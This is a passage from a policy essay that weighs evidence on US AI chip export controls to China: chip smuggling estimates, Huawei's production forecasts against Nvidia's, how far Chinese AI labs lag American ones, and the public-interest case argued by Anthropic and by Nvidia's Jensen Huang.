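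These ties are a reason to check the estimate, and later evidence has mostly supported it. But Epoch's study is only partly an independent check, because it used the CNAS method for estimating sales inside China, and Grunewald and Fist commented on it before publication. The court records, which are independent of both studies, make the low end of the CNAS range look implausible, though they don't confirm any particular total.

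Large-scale smuggling supports Anthropic's requests for better enforcement but weakens its claim that export controls have been "incredibly successful." If smugglers really supplied a third of China's compute, the controls were badly evaded. The prices of smuggled chips would help show how badly, but reports of them conflict. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, while Epoch says that resellers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If the lower price is right, the controls were only a minor obstacle for buyers who found a smuggler, but if the higher one is right, they made computing power much more expensive.

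### How many chips China can make

Anthropic says in *2028* that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, published in December 2025 to argue against selling the H200 to China. Anthropic does not mention that it used his high-output scenario. In his main scenario, Huawei makes less than 3% of Nvidia's total in 2025 and 1% by 2027, so Anthropic's figures favor the other side more than his main estimates do.

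McGuire multiplied the number of chips Nvidia and Huawei would each make by the performance of each chip. He took the performance figures from their published plans. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025, in line with a statement by Huang, and that its output would grow by 50% a year. His main scenario for Huawei used the top of the published estimates, 400,000 chips in 2025, and his high scenario doubled that number.

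| Year | Huawei's chips, high scenario | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chip count as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Huawei catches up in the number of chips but falls further behind in computing power, so the widening gap depends entirely on Nvidia's chips improving much faster than Huawei's. McGuire expects this because American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, on an older process. Huawei's own plans support this, since the chips it scheduled for 2026 have less raw processing power than its best chip of 2025.

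Other estimates for 2025 were mostly lower than McGuire's. The Commerce Department said that June that China would make 200,000 AI chips. By McGuire's account, the research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into a chip, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Some of the dies came from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which had made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

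China's production has probably improved since then. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to stop being the bottleneck, which would leave memory as the main limit. Huawei is making progress on memory too. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the *Financial Times*, says that Huawei's Ascend 950PR went into mass production in March 2026 with memory made in China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China only one generation behind in such memory. McGuire's high scenario still doesn't look too low, because it already allows Huawei two million chips in 2026, ten times what Commerce expected from all of China in 2025.

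Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on estimates of its chip output. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If it sold 400,000 chips in 2025, it took in nearly $19,000 for each. Two million chips in 2026 would bring in only $6,000 each, which is hard to believe in a country short of chips. One million, which matches McGuire's main scenario, would bring in a more plausible $12,000 each. The calculation is crude because Huawei also sells cheaper models and complete systems, but it is no evidence that Anthropic understated Huawei's output.

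Nvidia disputes the general picture. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact," and pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. The Wire China replied that even by Nvidia's numbers, Huawei's output would fall far short of Nvidia's. How well a model runs on a Huawei chip is also not evidence of how many of those chips exist.

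But Huang's main claim is that export controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Huawei could grow quickly because of the controls and still produce only a few per cent of Nvidia's total. Testing his claim requires an estimate of how Huawei would have done without the controls, which McGuire did not try to make.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment affect Huawei differently. Limits on selling chips to China give Huawei customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders with Huawei, and that Huang now puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Some of those orders would surely have gone to Nvidia if both governments had allowed it. Limits on selling chipmaking equipment restrict what Huawei can deliver to those customers. Huang's claim that the chip ban helps Huawei is therefore compatible with McGuire's claim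 that the equipment controls hold it back. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls, which makes it unlikely that they caused most of the effort.

Huang's argument is stronger over longer periods. The orders help pay for new factories, and the newsletter Geopolitechs predicts that Chinese customers and developers will become so used to local chips that Nvidia could not win them back even if Washington eased the controls. McGuire's forecast stops in 2027. If the purpose of the controls is to delay Chinese AI by a few years, his figures are good evidence that they can, but they are little evidence of whether China will need American chips in 2035.

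### Whether the shortage holds Chinese labs back

Chinese developers say that limited access to advanced chips holds them back. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours the controls, quotes Huawei's founder as saying that the company's chips "lag the U.S. by a generation."

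These statements deserve some weight, because a company trying to attract customers and investors does not gain by admitting it is short of equipment. But the speakers also have reasons to complain. DeepSeek might hope to persuade Beijing to let it import more chips, and a lab that has fallen behind would rather blame its hardware than its researchers.

Developers' choice of chips is better evidence than their statements. Grunewald and Fist report that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Labs were evidently willing to go to some trouble and take legal risks to use American ones. This shows that American chips are better for training, but not how much worse Chinese models are for lack of them.

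In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic is an interested party, but it had little reason to understate the gap, since it was arguing that the controls worked. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap in July.

A gap of several months is surprisingly small given such a large difference in chips. By Epoch's figures, 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and a third of China's, so China had about 9% of the total and the rest of the world had ten times as much as China. If American labs also used ten times as much compute on each training run, they should be about a year and a half ahead, using the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's 2028 forecast. A six-month lead corresponds to only about a twofold advantage in training compute.

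Several things could explain the difference. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, while a Chinese lab can concentrate a smaller supply on training. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch did not count, and distil American models. Anthropic emphasises these two explanations. Chinese labs also learn from published research. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. A rule on remote access would have little effect if Chinese labs keep up mainly through published research rather than rented chips.

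Critics of the controls offer another explanation, that the shortage forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The engineers do adapt. According to Wccftech, the Ascend 950PR supports a compact number format that DeepSeek's V4 model uses. The format stores each number in about four bits instead of eight or sixteen, so the same chip can hold and run a larger model. A lab with too few chips would look for this kind of saving.

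Chinese labs' efficiency gains narrow the gap with American labs only if American labs don't copy them. Suppose a Chinese lab with one tenth of an American lab's chips finds a way to get twice as much out of each. It now has one fifth of the American lab's effective compute. If it publishes the method and the American lab adopts it, the ratio returns to one tenth. Chinese labs have published a lot, so some of their efficiency gains have helped their American competitors.

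The H200 sales could have tested the claim that a shortage of chips was holding back Chinese AI models. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make before 2028 or 2029. A jump in the quality of Chinese models after sales on that scale would have been good evidence for the claim. But the Commerce Department had approved far fewer by November, and many of those may never have shipped.

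Part of the reason was Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy American chips. McGuire called China's refusal of them "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," since no country so short of computing power would otherwise turn them away. But the refusal continued after Washington had offered a far better chip, which makes it look more like a policy. Beijing may accept weaker models for a few years to build a chip industry, even if DeepSeek would choose differently.

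### What the facts imply for the public interest

Under Carpenter's standard, an accuser has to show that a policy moved away from a defensible account of the public interest. The evidence on smuggling makes it hard to argue that enforcement measures did so. Huang told the House committees that smuggling needs to be combated and that strong licensing rules are needed (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Nvidia had opposed chip tracking, but on 30 November it said it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use software that tracks its chips. This makes it difficult to call tracking a favour to AI labs.

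The case for the chip bans themselves depends on how far ahead one looks. For the next two or three years, the production figures support Anthropic's position. They also weaken the case for a popular compromise, selling China only chips that are no better than Huawei's. China's main problem is that it cannot make enough chips, so a million more of Huawei's quality would roughly double its supply. A limit on quality without a limit on numbers would therefore restrict China much less than it seems. Over ten years or more, Huang's warning about an independent Chinese industry becomes more serious, but the existing evidence cannot show whether he is right.

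The benefit must also justify the cost to American companies. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Huawei has taken only part of the business Nvidia has since lost there. If Huang is right that the market is worth $50 billion a year, Huawei's expected $12 billion is about a quarter of it. Part of the rest is computing power that Chinese companies want but cannot buy, and the controls are meant to deny them that power. But Beijing's restrictions caused some of Nvidia's losses, and lifting the American controls would not recover those sales.

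Export controls also burden other countries, and neither company says much about them. Tracking rules would apply to honest buyers as well as smugglers. According to Hendrix's transcript, Senator Tim Scott complained at the hearing about Chinese developers who use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Data centres there would lose customers if Congress restricted remote access, even though most of that business has been legal. McGuire counts it as a success that China has too few chips to build cheap, subsidised data centres abroad, and he acknowledges that developing countries might have found them attractive. Keeping Chinese infrastructure out of those countries is part of the benefit for Washington, but it leaves a university in Kenya that wants affordable computing power with one fewer supplier.
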